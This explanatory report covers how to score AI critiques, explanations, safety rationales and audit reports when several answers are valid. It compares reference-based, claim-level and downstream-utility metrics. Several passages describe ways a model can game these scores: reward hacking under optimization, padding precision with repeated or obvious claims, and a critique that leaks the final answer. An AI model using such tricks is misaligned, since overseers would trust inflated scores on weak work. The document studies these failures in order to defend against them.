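# Grading critiques, explanations, safety rationales and audit reports when many answers are correct

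## What are oversight outputs, and why can several good ones differ?

An oversight output is a text that helps someone judge an AI system or its work. The term covers critiques, explanations, safety rationales and audit reports. People rely on these texts because AI systems now produce far more code, analysis and advice than anyone can check line by line. They are awkward to grade because two competent reviewers can read the same program and write reports that are both right but have hardly a sentence in common.

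### The four kinds

A critique points out faults in a piece of work. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a function that should open files only inside one permitted directory. The function checks whether a file's path begins with the directory's name. A model-written critique pointed out that an attacker could get around this with a symbolic link, or with another directory whose name starts the same way. People who grade AI answers use critiques to decide what score an answer deserves. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports an early experiment on summaries in which graders who saw model-written critiques found 50% more flaws than graders who didn't. Programmers also use critiques to decide whether a code change is ready. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues,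 2025) reports that OpenAI's automatic reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside code changes a day by October 2025, and that programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments.

An explanation gives the reasons for a decision, and its reader wants to know whether to trust that decision. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four annotators whether one sentence follows from another, and why. One text gave the lowest price of newspaper preprints as 5 or 6 cents, and the annotators judged whether it followed that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator answered "neither true nor false", explaining that the text mentions only how low the price may be. Language models write explanations of the same form for their own decisions.

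A safety rationale is an argument that something is safe or unsafe, usually based on a written policy or a body of evidence. The two models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) label content under whatever policy the user supplies. For a post about cleaning products, a rationale might be that the policy bans instructions for making toxic gas, but the post only warns readers not to mix two cleaners, so it can stay. According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, the models output this reasoning separately from the label so that trust and safety staff, who moderate a platform, can audit why a post got its label.

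An audit report records what an investigator found when examining a model or the company behind it. It might state that a company tests every model for misuse before release, but that a dozen contractors can copy model weights without approval. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of safety and security at leading AI companies, lists confident investment and deployment as one aim, so investors and business customers are among the intended readers.

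### Where legitimate differences come from

Most of the evidence on variety comes from scientific peer review, where archives hold many independent critiques of the same work. Those critiques differ most in which faults each reviewer picks. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, studied 298 papers that the NeurIPS machine learning conference had sent to two separate committees in 2021. They used a language model to split the reviews into single claims and group claims that raised the same issue. A paper's seven or eight reviewers raised 27 distinct issues in total. A single reviewer covered about a fifth of those, and 81% of the issues were each raised by only one reviewer. The researchers estimated that the full pool of issues for a typical paper is about 90, using a method ecologists use to estimate how many species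 remain unseen.

Reviewers can also criticize the same part of a paper for different reasons. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) divides a criticism into its target, its claim about the target, and its evidence. Two reviewers may both object to Figure 2, one because it lacks error bars and the other because its colors are hard to read. In the study's sample of 82 papers from the Nature family of journals, a second human reviewer commented on the same target for 43.8% of the first reviewer's points, but made the same criticism for only 25.8%. Human and AI reviewers also tend to comment on different things. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), humans wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those about novelty or the paper as a whole, while AI systems wrote most of the technical ones.

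When two outputs differ only in wording or detail, it is easier to recognize that they make the same point, though a naive text comparison still misses the match. Liu and colleagues found that the other committee exactly restated 11.9% of reviewers' claims. The figure rose to 34.3% when they also counted the same point made at a different level of detail. For example, "Only one dataset and one task" and "please add a task such as defect detection" are the same complaint.

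Good critiques can also differ in which points they treat as most important. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, compare two objections to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best total consequences. One is that our moral reactions seem to depend on more than consequences, and the other is that the theory struggles with infinite amounts of value. They consider the first more central and the second easier to make airtight, and a sensible critic could lead with either. In a study by Kim and colleagues, pairs of scientists who rated the same criticisms agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time but on significance only 59.9%. Some of that gap arises because the significance scale had three levels instead of two. The gap remains under the study's preferred correction for chance agreement (0.82 for correctness, 0.44 for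 significance) but not under a more common one, Cohen's kappa (0.28 and 0.31). Importance is probably more contestable than truth, but these numbers don't establish that.

Finally, people can reach the same verdict for different but compatible reasons. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), annotators chose the same label for very different reasons on about 13% of items. Agreement on a verdict is therefore poor evidence that people reasoned the same way.

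### Differences that are errors

Two outputs may also differ because one is wrong, and the wrong one can closely resemble the right one. Cooper and colleagues give an argument meant to derive a moral duty from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all her beliefs are true, therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". Another critique opens with the same sentence but locates the "ought" in the second premise. Three raters gave the first critique 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, and the second 0.95, 1 and 1. The second is right because the first premise only reports what someone believes, and the moral content enters with the premise that all her beliefs, including her moral ones, are true.

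Even experts often make false claims. Liu and colleagues had a language model check reviewers' claims against 101 of the papers, and it found passages refuting 18.2% of the concrete claims. The true rate may be lower, because the check used the final published papers, and authors may have added the missing material after the review. Claims that both committees raised were refuted about as often as claims that only one raised, so agreement between committees does not separate valid differences from errors.

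Weber-Genzel and colleagues found a better way to separate errors from real disagreement. At least a month after writing their explanations, the annotators judged all of them, including their own, without seeing who wrote each one. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had explained it still accepted their own explanation. This removed 129 of 878 labels, but the 500 items still had 1.5 labels each on average, so much of the disagreement was real.

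Omissions are harder to catch than false claims, since a missing point leaves no text to check. Trivial complaints are a different problem because they can be true. In OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, McAleese and colleagues define "nitpicks" as small, unhelpful complaints. They ask which critique of a program is better, one that correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, or one that makes two minor but accurate quibbles. They had raters separately score whether a critique left out any severe issue, whether it caught a particular known bug, whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks, and how helpful it was overall.

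### Precision, recall and F1

Most scoring schemes reduce these errors to two numbers. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, split a critique into its smallest separate claims and count them:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct claims in the output}}{\text{all claims in the output}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{required points that the output makes}}{\text{all required points}}$$

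$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It lies closer to the lower of the two, so a critic with very low precision cannot get a high F1 even with perfect recall.

A claim in a critique can count as "correct" in different ways. Sun and colleagues ask whether each claim is factual. The scoring prompt in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) instead counts the claims that match a human reference critique, so a true point that the human did not make lowers precision.

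Suppose a program has five serious faults, and three critics review it. Each correct claim identifies a different fault.

| Critic | Claims | Correct claims | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Moderate | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Exhaustive | 12 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.47 |

Adding a claim to a list can never lower recall, but it usually lowers precision, because critics tend to list the claims they are surest of first and later ones are closer to guesses. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims caught more bugs, and that models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones.

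F1 weighs the two numbers equally, which may not suit the person reading. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately gave up some recall, because programmers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. They weigh what a comment can save against what it can cost. Let $p$ be the chance that the comment is right, $S$ the saving if it is, $V$ the cost of checking it and $F$ the damage from a false alarm. Each comment should then make this quantity as large as possible:

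$$pS - V - (1 - p)F$$

If catching a bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another fifteen, then a comment reporting a bug is worth showing when it has more than about a 27% chance of being right. A comment on style that saves four minutes isn't worth showing even if it is certain to be correct, because checking it takes five.

### Proxies and gaming

Precision, recall and F1 are proxies, which are measurable scores that stand in for the quality someone cares about. A proxy can track quality well across ordinary outputs but fail once people use it to choose outputs. This is known as Goodhart's law.

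*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which keeping the output with the highest proxy score helps with a few draws but hurts with many. A model can produce three outputs. Two appear 49% of the time each and have true quality 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears 2% of the time and has a quality of only 0.4, but a superficial feature inflates its proxy score. The proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the two common outputs are in the right order but the worst output ranks first. An output drawn at random has an average quality of 0.74. If a developer draws four and keeps the highest scorer, the average rises to 0.84, because the better common output usually wins. With a hundred draws, the rare output has probably appeared, and the average drops to 0.47.

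Training has a similar but stronger effect. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), heavy optimization pushes a model toward unusual outputs that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where surface features dominate the score. This failure isn't inevitable. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) distinguishes cases where the proxy score stays informative at the top of its range, cases where it stops tracking the goal, and cases where true quality falls as the score rises.

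Gaming means raising a score without improving the quality it is meant to measure, whether deliberately or as a result of training. The simplest way to do this is to repeat a claim. An output with one true claim and one false claim has a precision of one half. Adding two rephrasings of the true claim raises precision to three quarters but tells the reader nothing new. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) blocks this by letting each reference point match at most one claim.

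### Four sources of evidence

Each of the four main scoring methods relies on a different proxy. Comparison with a reference checks whether the output makes the same points as one that people wrote or approved in advance. Scoring by downstream utility measures whether the output helps with a later task, such as correcting the answer or predicting what a model will do. Human side-by-side judgment relies on which of the competing outputs for the same task people prefer. A model grader is a language model that scores or compares outputs, often using a rubric, a list of weighted criteria.

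These methods can be combined. *CriticEval*, a benchmark for critic models, gives its model grader human-annotated critiques as references. In *MM-CRITIC* (2025), the model grader scores each critique out of 10 against a reference critique whose score is fixed at 8.

Measures of critique quality can also favor different systems. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) compares two protocols, PER and Broadcast, for organizing models that solve math problems together. In one of its tests, the reviewer's critiques were more accurate under PER, with a precision of 0.88 against 0.72 under Broadcast. But useful critiques were taken up only 9% of the time under PER, compared with 74% under Broadcast, and Broadcast repaired more answers.

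### Three uses of a score

Whether a scoring method is good enough depends on what the score is for. When scores are used to rank systems, such as when choosing which critic model to buy, scattered mistakes matter little because they average out. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five model graders re-judge 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers that users had already voted on. Two of the graders agreed with individual votes only a little better than chance (kappa of 0.27 and 0.30), partly because single votes are themselves noisy. Yet both ranked the nine chatbots almost as the voters did, with a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 is an identical order. Averaging does not remove a consistent bias, however, and another of the five graders had a rank correlation of only 0.17.

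Deciding whether to accept a single output is harder than ranking systems, because errors can't average out over many outputs. A moderator reading one safety rationale needs to know whether that rationale is sound, and a grader's good record at ranking is weak evidence that it can tell. In *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025), a study of search engines, a baseline that marked every unjudged document as irrelevant agreed with human labels less often than chance, yet the system rankings it produced correlated 0.70 with the human ones.

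The third use is as a reward in training, where the score has to stay accurate while a model changes to raise it. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models, which score outputs for this purpose. Some of its questions have many right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and by a wider margin than any gap among the right answers. Otherwise training would favor one valid answer over others just as good, and the same would happen to valid critiques. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with how well each one picked the best of 16 answers, but it predicted training results much less well. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results, and some top scorers helped little when they came from a different model family than the model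 being trained. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which more accurate reward models also failed to produce stronger language models.

Trębacz and colleagues therefore build separate graders for training and for deployment. In training, they accept false alarms to catch as many mistakes as possible, and they can give the grader extra information about the task. The reviewer that programmers see in deployment has to work out what the code's author intended from the code alone and keep false alarms rare.

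## Can an output be scored against a reference answer?

The oldest way to score a text automatically is to write a good version in advance and measure how closely other texts resemble it. This works less well for critiques, because a good critique may word the reference's points differently or make different points altogether. Splitting texts into claims largely solves the wording problem. Different points are harder to handle, and the rule for scoring them can reverse the ranking of two critics.

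### Counting shared words

Early metrics counted the words an output shared with a reference answer. BLEU (2002), made for machine translation, measures how many of the output's words and short word sequences also appear in the reference. ROUGE (2004), made for summaries, mostly measures how much of the reference reappears in the output.

Suppose the reference critique of a program is "The path check fails to stop a symbolic link." Ann writes, "The path check manages to stop a symbolic link." Ben writes, "An attacker could get outside the folder using a symlink." Ann's critique is wrong but shares eight of its nine words with the reference, while Ben's correct critique shares only "the" and "a". BLEU multiplies together the overlap for single words and for longer sequences, so Ben's critique scores zero because it has no two-word sequence in common with the reference.

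Word overlap with a reference answer predicts human ratings weakly at best, and not at all on tasks such as ending a story, where the reference is only one of many good answers. *RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured this with Kendall's rank correlation, on which unrelated rankings score 0. BLEU reached 0.23 on sentences generated from structured data, about 0.15 on translations and 0.11 on summaries, but −0.02 on story endings. ROUGE did no better on story endings. BERTScore, a later metric that compares numerical representations of words instead of their spelling, reached 0.16 on them.

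### Scoring claim by claim

MetaCritique, the method that Sun and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces word counts with judgments about meaning. In its main version the language model GPT-4 does all the work, in three steps:

1. GPT-4 writes a reference answer to the original question, and a reference critique of the answer under review.
2. It splits both the reference critique and the candidate critique (the one under test) into their smallest self-contained claims.
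3. It judges the claims one at a time. For precision, it decides whether each claim in the candidate critique is true, given the question, the answer and the reference answer. For recall, it decides whether the candidate critique states or implies each claim in the reference critique.

A true claim therefore counts toward precision even if the reference critique doesn't contain it.

In one of the paper's examples, a model was asked who is lying injured in bed, given that Kevin is more physically versatile than Nick. It answered Kevin, which is wrong. The language model Vicuna-33B wrote a critique that called the answer correct and asked only for a clearer justification. GPT-4 split this critique into seven claims and marked five of them true, a precision of 0.71. It found that the critique covered two of the reference's five claims, a recall of 0.40. F1 is then 0.51 (the paper prints 10/39,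 half of what its own formula gives). The critique scores about half marks despite getting the verdict wrong, because the verdict counts for no more than the request for a more concise explanation.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on 100 question-answer pairs from 16 public datasets. The tasks were question answering, reasoning, summarization and entailment (deciding whether one text follows from another). They left out tasks such as code generation, where finding errors requires special tools. Each pair had one critique written by a person and two by language models. Two postgraduate students labeled every claim, and a third reviewed the labels and settled disagreements.

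GPT-4 agreed with the final labels on 85% to 89% of claims, depending on the task and on who wrote the critique. Another student, who labeled a random sample of 100 claims, agreed on 85% to 90%. Such a small sample leaves several percentage points of uncertainty, but GPT-4 was clearly in the same range as a person. GPT-4 was more accurate when it wrote the reference answer first. When it had to work out the right answer and check the claim in a single step, its accuracy at judging whether claims were true fell from 89% to 86% for human critiques and from 88% to 81% for model-written ones.

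The researchers then compared MetaCritique's F1 for each critique with a "gold" F1 calculated from the students' labels. The correlation was 0.84 for human critiques and 0.89 for model-written ones. When GPT-4 instead gave each critique a single overall rating from 1 to 7, the correlations with the gold F1 were 0.51 and 0.39. A version of MetaCritique that ran on weaker open models also did better than the overall ratings, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.71.

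### What the gold scores leave untested

The comparison favors claim-level scoring, so these figures are weaker evidence for it than they look. The students worked from the same lists of claims as MetaCritique and judged coverage against the same reference critiques, which GPT-4 had written. Their labels went into the same F1 formula, so the gold score differs from MetaCritique's only in who labeled the claims.

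GPT-4's overall rating had no such advantage. Suppose GPT-4 gave a critique 7 out of 7 for spotting a serious fault that the reference critique had missed. That fault would earn no credit for recall in the gold score, so GPT-4's good judgment would lower the correlation between its ratings and the gold scores.

The experiment shows that GPT-4 can do the claim checks about as well as a postgraduate, but it provides much less evidence on whether F1 against a GPT-4 reference is the right definition of a good critique. Human raters gave the reference critiques an average of 6.56 out of 7, so the references were good, although a good critique can still be incomplete. Higher-scoring critiques also led to better revised answers, which is more independent evidence for that definition because it doesn't rely on the gold scores.

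The definition also seems to favor long critiques. Human critiques averaged 3.3 claims, compared with 7.0 for the references and 8.1 for critiques by other models. By the students' labels, the human critiques were more accurate (precision 0.85 against 0.71) but covered slightly less (recall 0.51 against 0.54), and both groups had an F1 of 0.58. An expert who names the one decisive error and stops will usually miss most of a seven-claim reference, even if the other claims hardly matter. Sun and colleagues warn that recall suits creative tasks poorly, because nobody can collect every useful critique when many answers are good.

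### Points outside the reference

Few references come close to listing every valid point. The NeurIPS reviewers described earlier mostly raised different issues from one another, and so do models that review code. In *AACR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of code-review comments, three models all found the same point in only 11 cases, and a large share of the comments were each made by only one model. Any scoring rule therefore needs a way to handle points that are true but missing from the reference.

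*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to compare two answers, choose the better one and write a critique that supports the choice. A second model, which first learns from human critiques, writes one to five keypoints that a good critique of each pair should cover. A third model, the verifier, then labels each keypoint as matched, missing or misstated in the critique.

Suppose one keypoint is that answer B gets a multiplication wrong. A critique that points out the error matches the keypoint. One that says only that B is less detailed misses it, and one that says B calculated correctly misstates it. A critique that covers only part of a keypoint counts as missing it.

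Let $m$, $u$ and $e$ be the numbers of keypoints that the critique matches, misses and misstates. Li and colleagues define

$$P = \frac{m}{m+e}, \qquad R = \frac{m}{m+u+e}, \qquad \text{Keypoint-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

A misstated keypoint lowers the score more than a missing one because it reduces both $P$ and $R$. With three keypoints matched, one missing and one misstated, the score is 6/9, or 0.67. If the critic had omitted the misstated keypoint, the score would be 6/8, or 0.75.

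$P$ resembles precision, but its denominator counts only the keypoints that the critique addressed, not all the claims it made. A false claim about anything other than a keypoint therefore doesn't affect $P$.

Suppose a reference lists three faults in a program. Critique A makes four points, all true, and one of them is on the list. Critique B makes twelve points, of which three are the listed faults and nine are false.

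| Rule for unlisted points | F1 of A | F1 of B |
|---|---|---|
| Count them all as wrong | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Check each one against the facts | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Leave them out (Keypoint-F1) | 0.50 | 1.00 |

If unlisted points count as wrong, A's precision is 1/4, even though it contains no false claims. B has the same precision and higher recall, so B wins. If the points are instead checked against the facts, A's precision rises to 1 and B's stays at 1/4, so A wins. Keypoint-F1 gives B a perfect score despite its nine false claims.

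A grader can measure recall against a reference list but usually can't measure precision, because a point missing from an incomplete list may still be true.

Li and colleagues note in an appendix that Keypoint-F1 measures quality only relative to the keypoints supplied, and that their method doesn't rule out reward hacking, where a model learns in training to game its reward. They found no obvious sign of padding, since their model's critiques were about as long as those from competing methods. One of their models scored 19 out of 100 for agreement with human critiques when trained with Keypoint-F1, compared with 15 without it.

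For that evaluation, they switched to the rule in the first row of the table. If a critique makes $a$ claims, the human reference makes $h$, and the matches between them add up to $M$, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2M}{a+h}$$

Even the best critiques scored only 18 or 19 out of 100 on this measure. The critiques could have been false, left things out, or made good points the human hadn't thought of, and the score doesn't show which. A critique with ten claims that fully covers a four-claim reference can score at most 8/14, or 57 out of 100.

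### How code-review studies handle unlisted points

Recent studies of automatic code review and error checking differ in how they score findings that match no reference answer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) uses 150 planted errors in 30 pieces of work and counts any finding that doesn't match one of them as a false alarm. A reviewer's precision therefore falls when it correctly identifies a defect that was already in the work. The study discloses this, but its precision figures are still hard to interpret.

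*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) reports only how many reference findings a reviewer recovers, on the grounds that counting unmatched comments as false would be misleading. This is safer, but making wrong comments then does not lower a reviewer's score. In the example, B would get 3 out of 3 and A would get 1 out of 3.

Giving unlisted points their own label is much more informative than the F1 scores above. In *SWE-PRBench* (2026), a model grader labels each comment "confirmed" if it raises the same issue as a human reviewer, "plausible" if it is factually correct but unlisted, and "fabricated" if it makes a false claim or refers to code that the reviewer never saw. Plausible comments don't count as hallucinations, and each human comment can match only one of the system's comments. With these labels, critique A would have one confirmed point and three plausible ones, while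 B would have three confirmed and nine fabricated.

People can also check the comments against the code, without a reference answer. For *CodeReviewBench* (2026), annotators checked 150 comments from 11 review tools this way and found that 91 (61%) identified a real issue at the time of the review. They judged only those comments and didn't review the code from scratch, so the study doesn't measure how many issues the tools missed.

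A critic can still game precision when its claims are checked against the facts. Besides repeating true claims, it can state facts that are obvious in the subject area, as *Core* (2024), a study of factual precision in generated text, suggests. If critique B added twelve obvious truths about the program, such as which language it is written in, its precision would rise from 0.25 to 0.63 and its F1 from 0.40 to 0.77. B would then beat A without having added anything useful. *Core* addresses this by counting only claims that are informative and don't repeat one another. A simple way to test for the weakness is to add a sentence with no content and see whether the score changes. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) tried this on summaries, with additions such as a sentence asserting that the summary agrees with the document.

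### Using more references

Much of the evidence on improving references comes from grammar correction, where a system fixes the errors in a sentence and most sentences have many valid corrections. The obvious improvement is to collect more references. Most datasets have only one or two per sentence, although researchers later added eight per sentence to a standard test set.

*Inherent Biases in Reference based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (2018) estimated how much a limited set of references lowers a system's score. It calculated the score of a hypothetical perfect system that picks its corrections at random from the ones people write. Even short sentences have more than a thousand valid corrections on average. If a thousand corrections were all equally likely, the perfect system would match one of ten references 1% of the time. The true figure is higher because people prefer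 some corrections to others, but collecting every valid correction isn't feasible.

This repair may work better for critiques, as long as the grader compares claims rather than wording. Liu and colleagues estimated that a typical NeurIPS paper has a large pool of issues, though far fewer than a thousand. Still, a paper's reviewers together raised less than a third of them.

More references help because they bring the rules' scores closer together. Suppose a second reviewer adds A's three unlisted points to the list, which now has six faults. A's F1 is then 0.80 and B's is 0.33, whether the grader counts unlisted points as wrong or checks them against the facts, because every point still unlisted is false. Keypoint-F1 also scores A higher, at 0.80, but B still gets 0.67 because it doesn't penalize B's false claims.

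### Checking what the reference leaves out

*JELV* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the reference but also checks every correction that isn't in it. An unlisted correction counts as correct if the checker classifies it as grammatical, faithful to the original meaning and more fluent. If the checker is reliable, this has much the same effect as adding every valid correction to the reference.

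A chain of three language models, each reviewing the previous one's judgment, was fairly reliable, agreeing with the human labels 91% of the time. Scoring with three large models is expensive, so Zhan and colleagues trained a small classifier to imitate them, which agreed with the labels 79% of the time. About 15% of the changes it accepted were invalid. Many of the chain's mistakes involved very subtle changes, such as replacing "help build" with "foster", which the experts also had to discuss before they agreed.

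### Adapting the reference to the output

RevisEval creates a separate reference for each output. A language model revises the output to follow the instruction better, and a grader then compares the original with the revision. When the grader has to choose between two outputs, the reviser improves one, picked at random, and uses the other as guidance.

An example from Zhang and colleagues shows why this can help. The instruction was to classify the words "happy" and "joyful" into the correct word group. One response was "Happy -> Emotions", which leaves out "joyful", and the other was "Emotions". GPT-4's own answer was that the two words are synonyms. When that was the reference, the grader criticized both responses for not mentioning synonyms and preferred the incomplete one. When the reference was revised to "Emotions", the grader correctly preferred the second response.

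Revised references improved grading slightly on average. With GPT-4 as the grader, the average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.34 with revised references, against 0.32 both with human-written references and with none. The largest difference was on story endings, where human-written references lowered the correlation from 0.24 without a reference to 0.18, while revised references raised it to 0.25. For translation, human-written references were slightly better than revised ones (0.41 against 0.40, truncated to two decimals). Translations of the same sentence tend to resemble one another, so a human-written reference is already close to most good outputs.

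Older metrics such as BLEU and BERTScore also gained 3% to 10% in accuracy across the tests when they used revised references instead of a model's direct answer.

These tests covered general writing and question answering, and scoring critiques this way is riskier. A reviser can easily repair a clumsy sentence, but if a critique overlooks a serious bug, the reviser has to find the bug itself. If the reviser misses it too, the revised critique will look much like the original, and the original will get a high score even though it missed the bug.

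### Judging the result without a reference

The most radical fix is to score without a reference. Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026) do this for grammar correction in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*. Their model, SURE, takes only the original sentence and the corrected one. It gives an overall score and separate scores for grammar, faithfulness to the meaning and fluency. They trained it on 2,400 pairs of corrections for which three language models had all picked the same one as better. The pairs included small edits and complete rewrites.

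The researchers compared SURE with ERRANT, a standard metric that counts how many of a system's edits match the reference. ERRANT's scores for twelve correction systems had a correlation of 0.39 with a human ranking of those systems. When the researchers added two sets of fluent rewrites by people, ERRANT's correlation fell to −0.58, because the rewrites read well but contained few of the reference edits. SURE's correlation rose from 0.93 to 0.98.

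That drop exaggerates the problem somewhat, since two unusual entries can greatly change a correlation when there are only fourteen entries in total. ERRANT's choice between two corrections of the same sentence matched people's choice 63% of the time before the rewrites were added and 57% afterward. SURE's choice matched people's 80% of the time in both cases.

Dropping the reference may not be necessary. JELV keeps it and had correlations of 0.97 and 0.95 in the same test. JELV also adds a fluency score, so these correlations can't be attributed entirely to its second look at unlisted edits. But both methods avoid treating a correction as wrong just because nobody listed it.

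Training on rewrites made SURE better at comparing a rewrite with a conventional correction (79.2% agreement with people, up from 77.2%) but worse at comparing two conventional corrections (58.8%, down from 61.0%). Another drawback is that its training labels came from language models. When four people checked 50 of the labeled pairs, they reached a clear majority on 31, and the models' labels matched the majority on 24 of those.

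Grammar correction is also easier to grade without a reference than most oversight work. A reader can usually tell whether an error is gone by comparing the original sentence with the corrected one. With a critique of a large program, a grader can check each fault it lists, but has to know about a serious bug to notice that the critique missed it. Researchers testing audit reports often get around this by planting behaviors for the auditor to find, though this measures recall only for the planted behaviors.

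## Is a critique good if it leads to a better answer or a right verdict?

Researchers can grade a critique by its downstream utility, which is how much it helps someone who uses it. A good critique of a program should lead to fewer bugs, and a good critique of a summary should help an editor spot its mistakes. Researchers don't need a reference critique that lists every valid point, and two critiques that raise different faults score the same if they help equally. They do need a later task whose result someone can check, usually correcting an answer, finding its flaws or deciding whether it is right.

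### What a critique adds

A critique's utility is the success rate with it minus the success rate without it:

$$U = P(\text{success with the critique}) - P(\text{success without it})$$

The second term matters because a reviser who tries again without any help will sometimes fix the answer. Both rates should therefore come from the same reviser with the same number of attempts.

*RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a math problem about how many lawns three people can mow in two hours. Shawn takes 24 minutes to mow a lawn, and Dennis and Edward take 48 minutes each. A model calculated 5 lawns for Shawn and 2.5 each for Dennis and Edward, rounded each 2.5 down to 2, and answered 9. The right answer is 10, because the two half lawns add up to one.

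Suppose a reviser who tries again without a critique gets the right answer 40% of the time. One critique explains that the rounding throws away two half lawns, and the success rate rises to 80%. Another wrongly attributes the error to the conversion of hours to minutes but adds that the answer should be 10, and the success rate rises to 95%. The rounding critique has a utility of 0.40 and the conversion critique 0.55. The conversion critique scores higher, even though its only criticism is false, because the reviser can copy the answer. The rounding critique would be more useful to a person who wanted to know where the solution went wrong.

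One way to catch this is to remove the final answer from a critique before the reviser sees it. Another is to try the critique on the same mistake with different numbers. If the problem covers three hours, for example, rounding down gives 13 lawns instead of 15. The comment about rounding still helps with that version, but being told that the answer is 10 doesn't.

### Correcting the answer

Tang and colleagues built a benchmark that scores a critic by the correction that follows its critique. They collected 2,093 solutions to math and multiple-choice problems, about half of them right. The model under test critiques each solution step by step and then writes a corrected version. Its score is the share of final answers that are right, so a critic that left every solution unchanged would score about 50%. Including right solutions matters because a critic that objects to every solution will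 turn some right answers into wrong ones.

The table compares each model's score with how often it solved the same problems from scratch.

| Model | Reviewing another model's solution | Solving from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 65.6% | 59.3% |
| Mistral Large | 61.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 58.7% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57.2% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.8% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 58.6% |

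All six models, which are now old, beat 50%, but four of them would have done better by ignoring the solution and solving the problem themselves. GPT-4o, for example, scored 5.1 points above 50% when reviewing, but 3.5 points below its score from solving the problems from scratch. Even o1-mini's gain is uncertain, because it scored only 20% from scratch on one set of college math problems, about half what the other models scored. When the models reviewed their own solutions, all except o1-mini became less accurate.

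Another weakness is that the same model writes the critique and the correction in a single response, so it could solve the problem afresh and write a critique to match. Tang and colleagues had people check 100 responses for such shortcuts, and 98 gave the critique before the correction, as required. But this order doesn't show whether the critique guided the correction.

In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) use a separate critic model to critique an answer. The model that gave the answer then uses the critique to write five revisions. A judge model compares each revision with the original twice, with the order swapped to cancel any preference for the answer shown first. The critique's score is the share of the ten comparisons that the revisions win, with ties counting as half.

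Yu and colleagues trained five critics to raise this score on dialogue, summarization, question answering, math and code. For comparison, they trained the same critics on a judge model's choice of the better of two critiques. GPT-4 judged the final test. Revisions made without a critique scored 72.6%, and the table shows how many points each critic added.

| Critic | Untrained | Trained on opinions of critiques | Trained on revisions |
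|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −1.8 | −0.3 | +8.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | +0.9 | +0.9 | +9.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | +3.2 | +0.3 | +11.7 |
| Auto-J 13B | −2.9 | +1.6 | +6.2 |
| UltraCM 13B | −9.0 | +1.2 | +6.2 |

Critiques from the untrained Llama 2 7B led to a score of 70.8%, which was no better than the score with no critique. Without the subtraction, the model would look like a useful critic. Training on opinions of critiques left all five critics within two points of the baseline, so a critique that a model likes doesn't necessarily help.

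Because the judge is a language model, a revision that only looks better can count as a success. But the critics trained on revisions also led to more correct answers than the other versions did on ten benchmarks with known answers or code tests. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removes the judge from training by running the revised code in a sandbox.

The reviser can also be much stronger than the critic. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had Phi-4-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, critique the answers of the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, which then revised them. When a question counted as solved if any of 16 attempts was right, critiques raised the share solved from 83.8% to 90.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 77.8% to 90.8% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. With one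 attempt per question, the gains were 1.5 points on GPQA Diamond and 10.5 on IFEval.

Jin and colleagues didn't have the strong model revise without a critique, so these gains include the benefit of a second try. Another comparison suggests how large that benefit might be. For each question where they found a critique that had led the model to change a right answer to a wrong one, they reused that critique for all 16 attempts. This wiped out the gain on GPQA Diamond, leaving 83.3% solved. On IFEval the model still solved 88.0%, so most of the improvement there may come from the second try alone.

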